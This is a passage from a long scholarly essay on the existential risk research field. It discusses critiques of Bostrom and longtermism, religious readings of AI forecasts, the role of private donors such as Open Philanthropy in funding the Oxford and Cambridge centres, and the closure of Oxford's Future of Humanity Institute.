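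The criticism is harder to answer when it concerns what researchers pay attention to. A classification influences what researchers study, and Schuster and Woods think this one has led the field to ignore people who know a great deal about catastrophe. They cite Kyle Powys Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar, who says that Indigenous peoples have already suffered most of what others dread from the climate crisis, including the collapse of ecosystems, forced relocation and the loss of their cultures. Researchers studying how a society survives the end of its world could learn from these peoples' experience.

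Schuster and Woods also answer Bostrom's complaint that scholars neglect human extinction. In 2013 he found 900 papers on dung beetles in the Scopus database and fewer than 50 on human extinction. They repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but also 7,166 on genocide. In JSTOR, which mostly covers the humanities and social sciences, "human extinction" returned 66,809 results. That figure is implausibly high, since it exceeds the 43,926 results for "genocide", a subject with its own journals. JSTOR was probably counting any text that contained both "human" and "extinction". The Scopus figures support the more modest point that a search for Bostrom's chosen term misses related work under other names.

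Schuster and Woods also criticise the word "humanity". The philosopher Theodor Adorno warned that people can use it to disguise their own interests as everyone's. Schuster and Woods find little in Bostrom about who suffers most in a disaster, or about the economic system that leaves some people much more exposed than others. The minerals needed for advanced computers, for example, come largely from poor countries whose people have little say in what gets built. *Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a related criticism of AI safety research, using the philosopher Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West's picture of "Man" claims to include everybody but leaves out Black people.

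This criticism fits Bostrom's early essays better than later work. Avin and colleagues told Parliament that injustice makes catastrophes more likely, and Mani and colleagues mapped who depends on which cable. But neither group criticises capitalism in the way Schuster and Woods want. Both groups would probably reply that a government can protect a cable without first replacing its economic system.

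### Whether staying human is a failure

Bostrom's rule of thumb for moral action is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. By his definition, an outcome in which humans never become posthuman is not okay, so accepting the rule commits a reader to much more than the simple caution its wording suggests. Schuster and Woods say that the rule turns an optional future into an obligation.

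*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, the third chapter of Schuster and Woods's book, contrasts Bostrom with the existentialist philosophers, who shared his interest in mortality but did not treat it as a problem to solve. Martin Heidegger thought people care about their lives, and about others, partly because their time and possibilities are limited. Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon wrote about how sex and race shape the life a person has to make sense of. If care depends on vulnerability, a being that could never lose anything might have no reason to care about anything. Schuster and Woods therefore suspect that transhumanists would destroy part of what makes a long life worth wanting.

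A reviewer for the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective found this use of existentialism fruitful but called the shared word a coincidence. Bostrom uses "existential" to mean "about whether we continue to exist", and Heidegger's use of a similar word doesn't oblige him to offer a theory of the self. The argument about care would be equally strong or weak if Bostrom had called the subject "terminal risk".

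Schuster and Woods also present an objection to their own view. The philosopher Ray Brassier asks why it is reasonable to accept birth, suffering and death as fixed facts when people have always used tools and medicine to change their condition. Schuster and Woods answer that nobody has a duty to remake humanity just because it is possible, and that trying could do great damage. This defends people who want to stay as they are, but it gives no reason to stop others from living much longer, and anyone who takes antibiotics already accepts that some limits are worth removing.

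They also cite the theorist Claire Colebrook, who argues that Bostrom values intelligence above the human species itself. If intelligence must survive above all, less intelligent people may seem to matter less, and humans as a whole may seem to matter less than more intelligent machines. Bostrom doesn't draw the first conclusion. However, he defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humans, so he might not have to call it a catastrophe if benevolent machines replaced us and flourished. Many people would call it one, and they may find this the most disturbing part of his definition.

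Schuster and Woods admit that their alternative, existential philosophy, won't stop a catastrophe, and that people should go on using calculation to assess risks while criticising its limits. Their book is most useful as a guide to the value judgements in Bostrom's essays. It offers little help to someone who shares their values and needs to know whether a pandemic or a nuclear war is the greater danger.

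One of the existential risk scholars they criticise is Émile Torres, who was then publishing as "Phil Torres". They quote Torres defining an existential catastrophe as anything that permanently prevents humanity from exploiting most of its "cosmic endowment" to create what it values. Torres has since rejected that outlook. As a former believer, Torres knows the field unusually well, but may also assume that everyone else in it believed the same things for the same reasons.

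### Forecasts that resemble prophecy

Scholars of religion have noticed that some predictions about AI resemble religious stories about the end of the world. Robert Geraci's 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI" is about the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected intelligent machines to bring about a kind of paradise. An essay in Just Tech, a publication of the Social Science Research Council, uses his work to compare such forecasts with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings. In both, a new Eden follows a period of upheaval. Geraci also found that in both, people gain new and better bodies, which for Kurzweil means uploading the mind to a machine.

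The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the believers as well as the texts. For a 2019 article, she did fieldwork, online and in person, among transhumanists and groups concerned with superintelligent AI. She described both hope and despair about the future they expected. Her work can show what a forecast means to the people who believe it and how it affects their lives, but not whether it is right, which anthropologists don't usually try to settle.

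Torres goes further, calling TESCREAL a secular religion invented by atheists who missed the purpose and hope that religion had provided. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world at least since the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that this isn't sinister. Brennan also supports religion if the word covers any effort to work with others towards a better world. Brennan answers the suggestion that the movement is dangerous, but not the suggestion that people who need a forecast to be true may judge the evidence for it badly.

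A forecast can resemble an apocalyptic story and still be correct. Nuclear war would also bring fire from the sky, and that was no reason to ignore Bertrand Russell's warning about it in 1955. But if people like such stories enough to tell them about any powerful new technology, the fact that many people are telling one about AI would be only weak evidence of danger.

A made-up example shows how much the rate of false alarms matters. Suppose you think there is a one in ten chance that AI is a mortal danger, and that if it is, prominent people are certain to warn about it. If they would issue the same warnings half the time when there was no danger, hearing them should raise your estimate only to about 18%. If they would do so one time in twenty, it should rise to about 69%. The history of failed prophecies is a reason to think the rate of false alarms is high, and so to give the warnings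 themselves less weight. Someone who has checked the arguments behind the warnings can still judge the danger on those arguments.

The likeness to religion is also closer in some cases than in others. Geraci wrote mainly about optimists, who expect machines to bring salvation. An asteroid that kills everyone leaves no chosen people and no new Eden, a difference central to Moynihan's history of the idea of extinction. Longtermists fit the religious pattern more closely if they expect either extinction or a near-perfect future among the stars, with few outcomes in between. That expectation should raise suspicion, since most large changes in history have turned out to be a mixture of good and bad.

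Many AI scientists also reached this worry without starting from modern transhumanism. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. In 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who spent decades developing the neural networks behind current systems, began to warn about extinction in 2023, mainly because the systems had improved faster than they expected. Bostrom's arguments had been around for years by then, so their opinions are not wholly independent of his. But they knew the technology much better than he did, and their alarm is hard to explain as a legacy of the Extropian movement.

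### The point of view of the universe

Amia Srinivasan, a philosopher at Oxford, reviewed *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, in the *London Review of Books* in 2015. In the review, "Stop the Robot Apocalypse", she objected on moral grounds to the impersonal standpoint from which effective altruists decide what to do, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe. From that standpoint, one person's suffering counts exactly as much as another's, and it makes no difference who helps. She also thought the movement said too little about the political and economic arrangements that keep people poor.

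In his book, MacAskill describes visiting a hospital in Ethiopia that treats women with severe childbirth injuries and meeting some of the patients. He later decided not to favour the charity that supports it, since that would mean putting these women ahead of others merely because he happened to know them. A critic of the impersonal standpoint can answer that meeting someone in need does give you a reason to help, and that a person who feels no such pull has lost something important. Gebru reacted similarly when she first heard of effective altruism. She told Truthdig that it made giving abstract and cut donors off from the people around them.

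This objection is persuasive about friendship and personal giving but less so about government, and the centres mostly advise governments. Citizens expect officials to be impartial. Few would call it cold for a government to store food for strangers, and a minister buying vaccines should not favour people she has met.

The standpoint becomes harder to accept when it includes everyone who might ever live. Bostrom has argued that a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can then outweigh the certain deaths of many living people. Yudkowsky once made a related argument that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Torres asks what longtermists would refuse to do if they thought paradise depended on it.

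Brennan answers that moral philosophers of every kind discuss repugnant cases to find where a principle breaks down, and that Torres gives hardly any examples of people acting on these particular cases. Effective altruists have a phrase, "getting off the crazy train", for declining to follow an argument past a certain point, though Brennan admits that nobody has a principled way to decide where that point is. Brennan also says that no significant number of people have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. Gebru, however, recalls someone who had been to an effective altruism conference telling her that even a very small chance of extinction was a reason to put AI first. Her account is second-hand evidence about the conference, but it suggests that people were making the argument.

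People can worry about extinction without adopting the point of view of the universe. A one in a million reduction in the chance of everyone dying would save, on average, about 8,000 of the people now alive. That may be worth a good deal of money even if future people count for nothing. Brennan makes the same point about AI. People who fear it mostly expect it to become dangerous within decades, when it would kill them and their children, so their real disagreement with Torres is about the facts.

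Philosophers who reject utilitarianism have given other reasons to care about humanity's survival. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we value, such as curing cancer or writing a novel, would seem pointless if humanity were about to end. We therefore depend on future people more than we realise, but this doesn't mean we have to maximise their number. Bernard Williams thought it reasonable for humans to take humanity's side simply because they are human. Even someone who agrees with Srinivasan about effective altruism can therefore support most of what CSER does, but can't easily accept a ranking of risks that depends on trillions of possible people.

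### A centre that studies apocalypse

Humanities scholars can also study catastrophe without using the idea of existential risk. In 2021 Heidelberg University opened the Käte Hamburger Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies (CAPAS), with funding from Germany's federal research ministry. Its founding directors were Robert Folger, a scholar of Spanish and Latin American literature, and Thomas Meier, an archaeologist. It hosts visiting fellows from many disciplines, so it resembles CSER more in its organisation than in its questions.

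Scholars at CAPAS study how people have imagined the end of the world and how they have lived through the end of their own world. The sixteenth-century conquest of Mexico, for example, destroyed the Aztecs' state and religion, and the epidemics that came with it killed a large part of the population. It was not an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Many Aztecs survived and had to make a life afterwards, which is why the centre's name includes "post-apocalyptic".

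The two approaches lead to different questions about the same event. For a huge volcanic eruption, a researcher at CSER might ask how far harvests would fall and which countries would run out of food. A researcher at CAPAS might ask whether survivors of past eruptions saw them as divine punishment, whom they blamed, and who gained power by explaining them. The CAPAS researcher can learn as much from false beliefs and prophecies as from true ones, while for CSER a false prophecy is a mistake to avoid.

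This makes CAPAS a poor source of advice on how much to spend on asteroid defence. But its subject includes why people believe some warnings of disaster and laugh at others, which a risk estimate leaves out. The atomic scientists thought about this when they put a clock on the cover of their magazine, and anyone who now wants governments to prepare for an unfamiliar danger has to think about it too.

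## Who pays for the centres, and whether donors shape the research

The German government pays for the Heidelberg centre. Existential risk centres have relied much more on private donors, several of whom made their money in technology and were worried about AI before they donated. Critics suspect that the donors' views have influenced the research. To judge whether the critics are right, it helps to know who gave what and how a donor's opinion could affect what a researcher publishes.

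### The gifts and grants

A competitive academic grant differs from a gift in that expert reviewers, rather than the donor, choose who gets it. The distinction isn't always clear. Open Philanthropy, the main donor to the two Oxford institutes, calls its payments grants and publishes its reasons for many of them. But its own staff or a committee chose the recipients, so the payments were closer to gifts.

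Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has directed more than $4 billion to causes of all kinds since 2014. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totalling a little over $20 million, and six to GPI, totalling about $17.6 million.

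| Donor | Recipient | Year | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Martin | University of Oxford, with a small part for FHI | 2005 | Over £70 million in all | Gift |
| Elon Musk | FLI | 2015 | $10 million | Gift |
| Leverhulme Trust | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2015 | £10 million | Competitive grant |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | CSER | By 2020 | £1.8 million, then £1.3 million | Foundation grants |
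| Isaac Newton Trust | CSER | By 2020 | £669,000 | Foundation grant |
| Individual philanthropists | CSER | By 2020 | £4.8 million | Gifts |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | 2017 | £1,620,452 | Close to a gift |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | 2018 | $12,250,810 | Close to a gift |
| Open Philanthropy | FHI | 2021 | $3,121,861 | Close to a gift |
| Open Philanthropy | GPI | 2018 | £2,410,953 | Close to a gift |
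| Luke Ding | GPI | 2018 | Over £1 million | Gift |
| Shamil Chandaria | GPI | 2018 | £1 million | Gift |
| Open Philanthropy | GPI | 2020 | $3,298,715 | Close to a gift |
| Open Philanthropy | GPI | 2021–2023 | $11.2 million in four grants | Close to a gift |

GPI depended on donors from the start. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* lists its seed grant as £2,410,953 over five years, often rounded to £2 million. Ding, a financier, secured several of the core academic posts, including those of Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, according to the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens*.

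FHI came to depend on donors later. In 2017 its income was about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants, and its funders included the European Research Council and the Leverhulme Trust. In July 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended giving it up to £13,428,434 over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*, part of this depended on successful hiring, and $12,250,810 had been committed by the page's last update. The full award would have been worth about £4.5 million a year, more than four times FHI's whole income in 2017, so FHI could expect most of its money to come from one donor.

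CSER's early money came from a wider mix of sources. Much less is public about its income in 2025 and 2026. The clearest item is the Future of Life Institute's five-year grant towards the director's post. If it began when Matthew Connelly arrived in 2023, the grant was still helping to pay for the post in 2025 and 2026. Because the grant supports only one post, it doesn't show CSER's total income or how much of it came from competitive grants.

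This grant also passed between two organisations that Jaan Tallinn helped to create. He has done much of his own giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks several people to assess applications and then advises him and other donors. Musk's gift to FLI also reached researchers indirectly, because FLI used much of it for a grant competition. Researchers can therefore end up competing for money that began as a gift, although the donor has still chosen the subject.

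The FTX Future Fund was a large donor for less than a year. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded it, and MacAskill was one of its advisers. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) lists commitments of $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy and about $7 million for items such as fellowships and prizes at these and other organisations linked to MacAskill. These organisations build the effective altruism movement and advise donors, so the sums don't show what the research centres received. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund dissolved. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. A field with few large donors can lose much of its expected income in a week for reasons unrelated to its research.

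### Choice of topic

Donors' most visible influence is on what researchers study. Open Philanthropy's 2018 award to FHI was for work on AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", FHI's word for the study of what most affects humanity's long-run future. An earlier grant paid for FHI to hire Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist. FHI may well have wanted to expand in these directions anyway, but it could expand much faster because a donor agreed.

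Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, argue that effective altruist funders set out to steer academic research towards their own goals. They combined three long-running studies. One drew on 46 interviews, conducted between 2016 and 2021, with people in effective altruism, transhumanism and existential risk research, and they added another 15 interviews on AI safety. Taillandier works at the Leverhulme Centre, so she knows this world first-hand but may have a stake in how people see it.

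Their study of tropical diseases shows how the steering can work. Health specialists had coined the term "neglected tropical diseases" to distinguish illnesses such as leprosy and dengue fever from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, which got more attention. Max Dalton, who had no background in tropical medicine and later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism, put all three back in the neglected group because they too were underfunded compared with other diseases. Giving What We Can used his work to justify its ranking of charities, so donors who followed the ranking gave according to his definition, even though the specialists still had their own.

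Such rankings can change when the evidence changes. In 2012 Giving What We Can lowered its estimate of how much good deworming pills do, after others found serious errors in the underlying figures. The correction was possible because researchers can treat some children and not others and compare the results. Nobody can run such a trial on human extinction, so a donor who puts the wrong existential risk first may do so for decades without finding out.

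Donors can choose a research topic without choosing the findings. A cancer charity pays for cancer research, and nobody thinks this makes its trials dishonest. But donors' choices can mislead anyone who treats the amount of research on a danger as a sign of how serious it is. Donors' priorities may partly explain why Jehn and colleagues found far more work on AI than on ecosystem collapse. They can't be the whole reason, since climate change came a close second to AI and is a low priority for these donors.

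### Hiring and recruitment

In its published reasons for supporting FHI, Open Philanthropy (2017) listed "values aligned with effective altruism" among the researchers' strengths. A research council would not normally count an applicant's moral outlook as a strength. If FHI's managers read this and wanted another grant, they had a reason to prefer candidates who shared those values, even if nobody told them to.

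But in the same document, Open Philanthropy complains that FHI's junior researchers got too little supervision, and that the institute knew too little about machine learning and biotechnology, which might harm its credibility. It was pleased that some recent recruits had a background in machine learning. This too is donor influence on hiring, though most outside scholars would probably welcome it. FHI's staff reviewed the page before it was published, so the praise and the complaints may be more diplomatic than what people said in private.

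The outside faculty on FHI's appointment panels could reject a weak candidate whom a donor would have liked. They had less power over who applied or what happened when the money ran out. Open Philanthropy gave GPI $3,298,715 specifically to hire more early-career fellows without permanent posts. These fellows may need the same donor to renew the funding within a few years.

Recruitment into AI safety starts well before a job interview. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how people join and stay in the field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they describe it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four of its activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading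 group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models, while still reading the forums in the evenings. By then, much of what the student reads comes from people who followed the same path.

Donors can strengthen each of these activities. A prize, for example, encourages people to work on a particular question, and its judges decide what counts as a good answer. Ahmed and colleagues say that many of the FTX Future Fund's grants enlarged the effective altruist and longtermist communities and increased their influence on how outsiders think about AI.

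Their study describes one community closely but doesn't compare it with others. They deliberately left out AI ethics, so they can't show that AI safety is any more closed than that field. Other scholars, such as physicists and Marxist historians, also have reading groups, mentors and prizes. The four activities also tell us more about AI safety at large than about a university centre such as CSER, where someone may work on volcanoes. Evidence that money helped a community grow doesn't show that it changed anyone's findings. The study appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper. The editors started from the view, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say, so the issue is likely to focus more on signs of capture than on signs of independence.

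The way AI safety researchers publish may also increase donors' power. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a parallel system in which young researchers can find training and money and publish their own work without leaving the field. They have a practical reason to skip journals, since people who expect human-level AI within two years don't want to spend a year waiting for referees. But if researchers can build careers without journals, funders make the judgements that referees used to make. GPI's philosophers and most of CSER's staff still publish in journals, so the problem is smaller there.

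### Self-censorship

Researchers who expect a donor to punish criticism may keep quiet even if the donor would have welcomed it. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp, who first released "Democratising Risk", their critique of the field's methods, at the end of 2021. In an account Cremer posted at the same time, the two called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written. They had reached the 28th version and had shown it to more than twenty reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected scepticism.

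Some of these readers helped a great deal. Others said that the community was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and that the "techno-utopian approach" did not exist or was not dominant. Cremer says that this second group then tried to stop the paper from being published, mostly for fear of offending donors who favoured that approach. Senior scholars privately told Cremer and Kemp that criticising leading effective altruists could cost them or their institutions money from Open Philanthropy and similar sources. The two lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. Other effective altruists thanked them privately but asked not to be named.

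Several funders replied under the post. MacAskill said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help find money for critical work. Another grant-maker wrote that such criticism would not count against anyone in his decisions. A third said whoever had warned the two about funders had not spoken for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds, a smaller grant-maker, said EA Funds was interested in paying for critiques.

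The post doesn't name anyone who gave the warnings or explain what "tried to prevent" meant in practice. One reader asked whether the threat to their funding was real or imagined, and Cremer wrote that they didn't know if the fears were justified. The post is therefore good evidence that some senior people were afraid and passed their fear on to younger colleagues, but not that a donor ever punished anyone. The funders' assurances don't settle whether the fears were justified, because it is easy to promise tolerance in public once a paper is out.

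Donors' later actions are more informative. Open Philanthropy paid for Jehn and colleagues' count of the field's publications, although Kemp was on the team. A grant to a whole team is weaker evidence than a grant to Kemp himself, and one case can't show how donors treat less prominent critics. Still, the grant would be unlikely if donors kept a blacklist.

The problem would remain even with well-meaning donors, because most people find more faults in an argument when they dislike its conclusion. In the comments, one reader said the paper took on too much and asserted more than it argued, which he thought explained most of the hostility. He added that people who keep making bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. That sounds reasonable, since money is limited, but a donor who followed this rule could cut off critics while sincerely believing that the only issue was quality.

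### Donors with money in AI companies

Some donors also stand to gain or lose from what governments do about AI. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led the first large funding round of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Moskovitz also invested in that round. Such ties are older than most of the centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an independent group that Yudkowsky founded in 2000, was among the first to warn that AI might cause human extinction, and its lead donor was the investor Peter Thiel. Campos and Schiff recount in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became the company's first investor.

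It is unclear how this financial interest affects the research. A donor who cared only about returns would be unlikely to fund public warnings that AI might kill everyone, though AI companies' own motives for such warnings are a separate dispute. The interest is more likely to affect which remedies seem sensible. An investor in a company that promises to be careful has more reason to like the advice that careful companies should build advanced AI than the advice that nobody should. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field leans towards the first kind of advice.

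The dates suggest that Tallinn wasn't motivated simply by self-interest. He helped to found CSER about nine years before he invested in Anthropic. In 2023 he signed FLI's open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, which would have delayed Anthropic's products. He may have invested partly because he hoped to make the technology safer, as he and others in his position often say. But a researcher who takes his money may hesitate to write that Anthropic is reckless, whatever Tallinn would think.

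Medical journals deal with a similar problem by making authors declare who paid them and what shares they own. A paper on AI regulation could easily include the same declaration. The declaration would matter much less in a study of where to lay submarine cables.

### What defenders of the donors say

Defenders reply that ordinary funders would never have paid for this work. Sandberg recalls that FHI began without the track record that grant-giving bodies look for. A donor who cares about a neglected subject can get it started, and such a subject by definition has no other funders.

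This argument is persuasive about 2005 but less so about later years. By 2017 FHI got most of its money from academic grants, and the Leverhulme Trust had put £10 million into a new centre at Cambridge. By then, private donors mostly offered stability. Academic grants arrive at irregular times, and FHI had only about £327,000 in unrestricted reserves. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was meant to add £1 million to these reserves, so that FHI could offer someone a job before it knew whether a grant application had succeeded. This benefits researchers, but it also makes their security depend on one donor, and they would have more to lose if that donor left.

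Private patronage is also common in universities. Oxford accepted £150 million from Stephen Schwarzman, the chairman of the private equity group Blackstone, partly for an institute on the ethics of AI. ITPro's *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research* called it the largest single donation to a British university. The gift is several times what Open Philanthropy gave FHI and GPI together. An objection in principle to Moskovitz's money would therefore also apply to much of Oxford's other funding.

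The British Academy paper *Philanthropy and global (dis)order* discusses critics from the left and the right who think that giant foundations such as Gates and Wellcome have too much influence over research and health. Funding from such foundations can do harm even where it is common. The existential risk centres have also had fewer donors than most of Oxford. A biologist whom Wellcome turns down can apply to a research council or a cancer charity, but the Global Priorities Institute would have had trouble replacing Open Philanthropy.

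In *Billionaire philanthropy*, Thorstad (2024) argues that a few donors decide much of what gets funded across effective altruism, and that they favour the methods and views that brought them success in business, which may not suit the problems they now work on. He thinks the donors' conservative instincts may help explain why the movement has responded so mildly to criticism of its institutions. He draws his comparisons from the Christianisation of Roman philanthropy and America's Gilded Age, so they suggest what donors tend to do but don't show what effective altruism's donors have done.

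Donors' money has paid for a good deal of dissent, including Thorstad's, and this is the best reply to the charge that donors shape the research. The EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* lists several papers in which he attacked premises that many longtermist donors hold. In one he argued that if the risk of extinction stays high in every future century, protecting humanity in this century achieves much less than longtermists suppose, because people will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. The list also includes a paper in which Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden concluded that, in standard population models, reducing existential risk is not uniquely cost-effective. A summary of Thorstad's argument was on the forum by August 2022, and Open Philanthropy supported the institute again in February 2023 and, as Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* records, in October 2023.

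Cambridge researchers have published critics too. Beard and Hobson's *Anthology of Global Risk* includes Cremer and Kemp's paper and the history of the field that Torres co-wrote. This shows that CSER's staff could publish a direct attack on the field's founders and its dependence on rich donors. The example is slightly weaker than it looks, because Kemp worked at CSER and the history is much milder than Torres's later essays.

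Donors may also tolerate some kinds of dissent better than others. Thorstad's GPI papers challenge an argument about the value of the future, and a donor who enjoys philosophy may gladly fund them. A study of whether Moskovitz should have so much power over the field would test donors' tolerance more.

### Telling selection from influence

Donors might choose researchers who already agree with them, or they might change what researchers conclude. Most of the evidence so far suggests that they choose like-minded researchers. Open Philanthropy said it liked FHI's values, and researchers such as Bostrom held their views long before Open Philanthropy existed.

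A donor's choice of whom to fund can mislead outsiders even if every researcher is honest and nobody changes their mind. Suppose there are a hundred researchers, and half of them think AI is the greatest danger to humanity. A donor who agrees funds forty of those fifty and ten of the others. Four-fifths of the funded researchers then hold the donor's view, and a minister who consults them will hear what sounds like a strong consensus. The remedy is to consult researchers the donor didn't choose, or to find more donors.

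If donors change researchers' conclusions, the remedy has to protect the researchers themselves, for example with permanent posts, so it would be worth finding out how often this happens. A study would need to compare how funded researchers' writing changed after they got the money with how the writing of similar researchers who applied and were turned down changed. Looking only at the funded researchers isn't enough, because AI has improved so quickly that many people with no donor have also become more worried about it.

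Open Philanthropy could probably supply some evidence on whether its funding shapes research. It set the size of several grants by combining the judgements of a committee. If it kept the committee's scores and shared them, outsiders could compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should have started with similar abilities and opinions. If only the funded applicants later moved closer to the donor's views, the money would be the most likely explanation.

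The end of the FTX Future Fund offers another comparison, because its grantees lost their donor for reasons unrelated to their writing. If fear of the donor had kept some of them quiet, they should have become more critical afterwards than people with other funders. But many will have sought funding from Open Philanthropy, whose priorities were similar, and anyone who left the field would have stopped publishing on the subject.

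None of this would reveal papers that researchers chose not to write because of a funder. To find out about those, someone would have to survey researchers anonymously about whether they had dropped or softened an argument for that reason, and compare those who depend on one donor with those in permanent posts. Cremer and Kemp's private correspondents suggest that such cases exist, and a survey could show how common they are.

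## How two Oxford institutes lost their university home

Money, publications and influence were not enough to keep either FHI or GPI open at Oxford. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but the university closed the institute in April 2024 with much of that money unspent. GPI, which worked under the same faculty and had the same main donor, closed in July 2025. Both had published a great deal, and FHI had readers in governments and technology companies.

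### FHI's last years

In its first years, FHI shared offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, a group of philosophers. Bostrom tried to spare his staff the usual distractions of academic life. They did not have to teach and, over time, felt less pressure to publish in journals. In a 2018 poem that Sandberg reprints, Bostrom called Oxford a "big creaky wheel" but was grateful that its inefficiency left "hiding places" for an institute as odd as his.

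It became harder to hide as FHI grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and hold conferences, all of which had to go through the faculty's administrators. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. An FHI administrator jokingly made this amount of work a unit of measurement called "the Oxford".

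The faculty had complaints too. According to Ough, FHI staff used Gmail instead of the university's Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept getting the bill. These problems were small, but faculty staff had to deal with each one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator before helping set up CSER, later wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

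In 2020 FHI became subject to a freeze on hiring and fundraising. Sandberg says the faculty imposed it, while Ough attributes the hiring freeze to the university and dates it to late in the year. FHI could sometimes negotiate an exception, and Open Philanthropy still listed a grant to it in 2021, but the freeze stopped some work. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who had led a project forecasting the first wave of Covid-19, wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic money, part of which would have paid outside software engineers. Accepting the money through the university proved too difficult, and the extension never happened.

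The freeze did so much damage partly because FHI's researchers were on short contracts. Oxford makes it very hard to dismiss anyone, so FHI hired researchers for two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, offered an extension to about 30% of them. This let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates, but FHI had to keep recruiting to stay the same size, and under the freeze it shrank quickly. When Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs there, left in June 2022, FHI had no more staff than when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator.

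The largest team at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became an independent organisation. That August, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

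### Explanations of the closure

In a three-sentence public statement, Oxford said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided after doing so to close FHI. It acknowledged FHI's contribution to an emerging field and said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford were likely to continue this work. Oxford did not say what was wrong with the existing structure, and it replied to Ough's detailed questions with the same statement. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it was closing FHI because it didn't have the operational capacity to manage it.

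Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he agrees with this more than his tone suggests. He too says that the faculty had limited capacity for FHI's hiring, which is one reason so much of the 2018 grant was left over. He and the university differ mainly over whether the faculty should have found that capacity or FHI should have demanded less of it. His account explains how the institute shrank but not why the faculty wanted a freeze.

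However, Sandberg also acknowledges FHI's own mistakes. He says that it did not put enough effort into university politics and social ties to form a stable relationship with the faculty. Several times it sent messages to other parts of the university without realising how people there would take them. It also kept its informal habits for too long as it grew. Sandberg deposited this report in Oxford's repository, which lists it under the Philosophy Faculty, four days before the closure.

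Cotton-Barratt had made a similar criticism in his resignation letter, which he showed to Ough. He praised Bostrom as a thinker but said that he delegated badly, communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back by about a year. It is valuable evidence because Cotton-Barratt wrote it while FHI was still open, in the hope of improving it.

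Bostrom's own explanation is more about culture. He speaks of a "pressure to conform" in *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a report on the closure in the student newspaper Cherwell. He told Ough that the faculty expected to hire someone to teach ancient philosophy and then, forty years later, to hire a replacement, while FHI wanted to change its subjects as the world changed. But pressure to use a particular email program is very different from pressure over opinions, and Ough reports nothing to suggest that the faculty tried to stop FHI from publishing a paper or reaching a conclusion.

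The faculty's rules did affect the research indirectly. Sandberg says that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. He says it also struggled to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, which in some cases practically prevented it from hiring people from under-represented groups. Bostrom's complaint is therefore fairly strong on hiring. A philosophy faculty might reply that it can't easily judge a senior biologist, yet its name is on the appointment.

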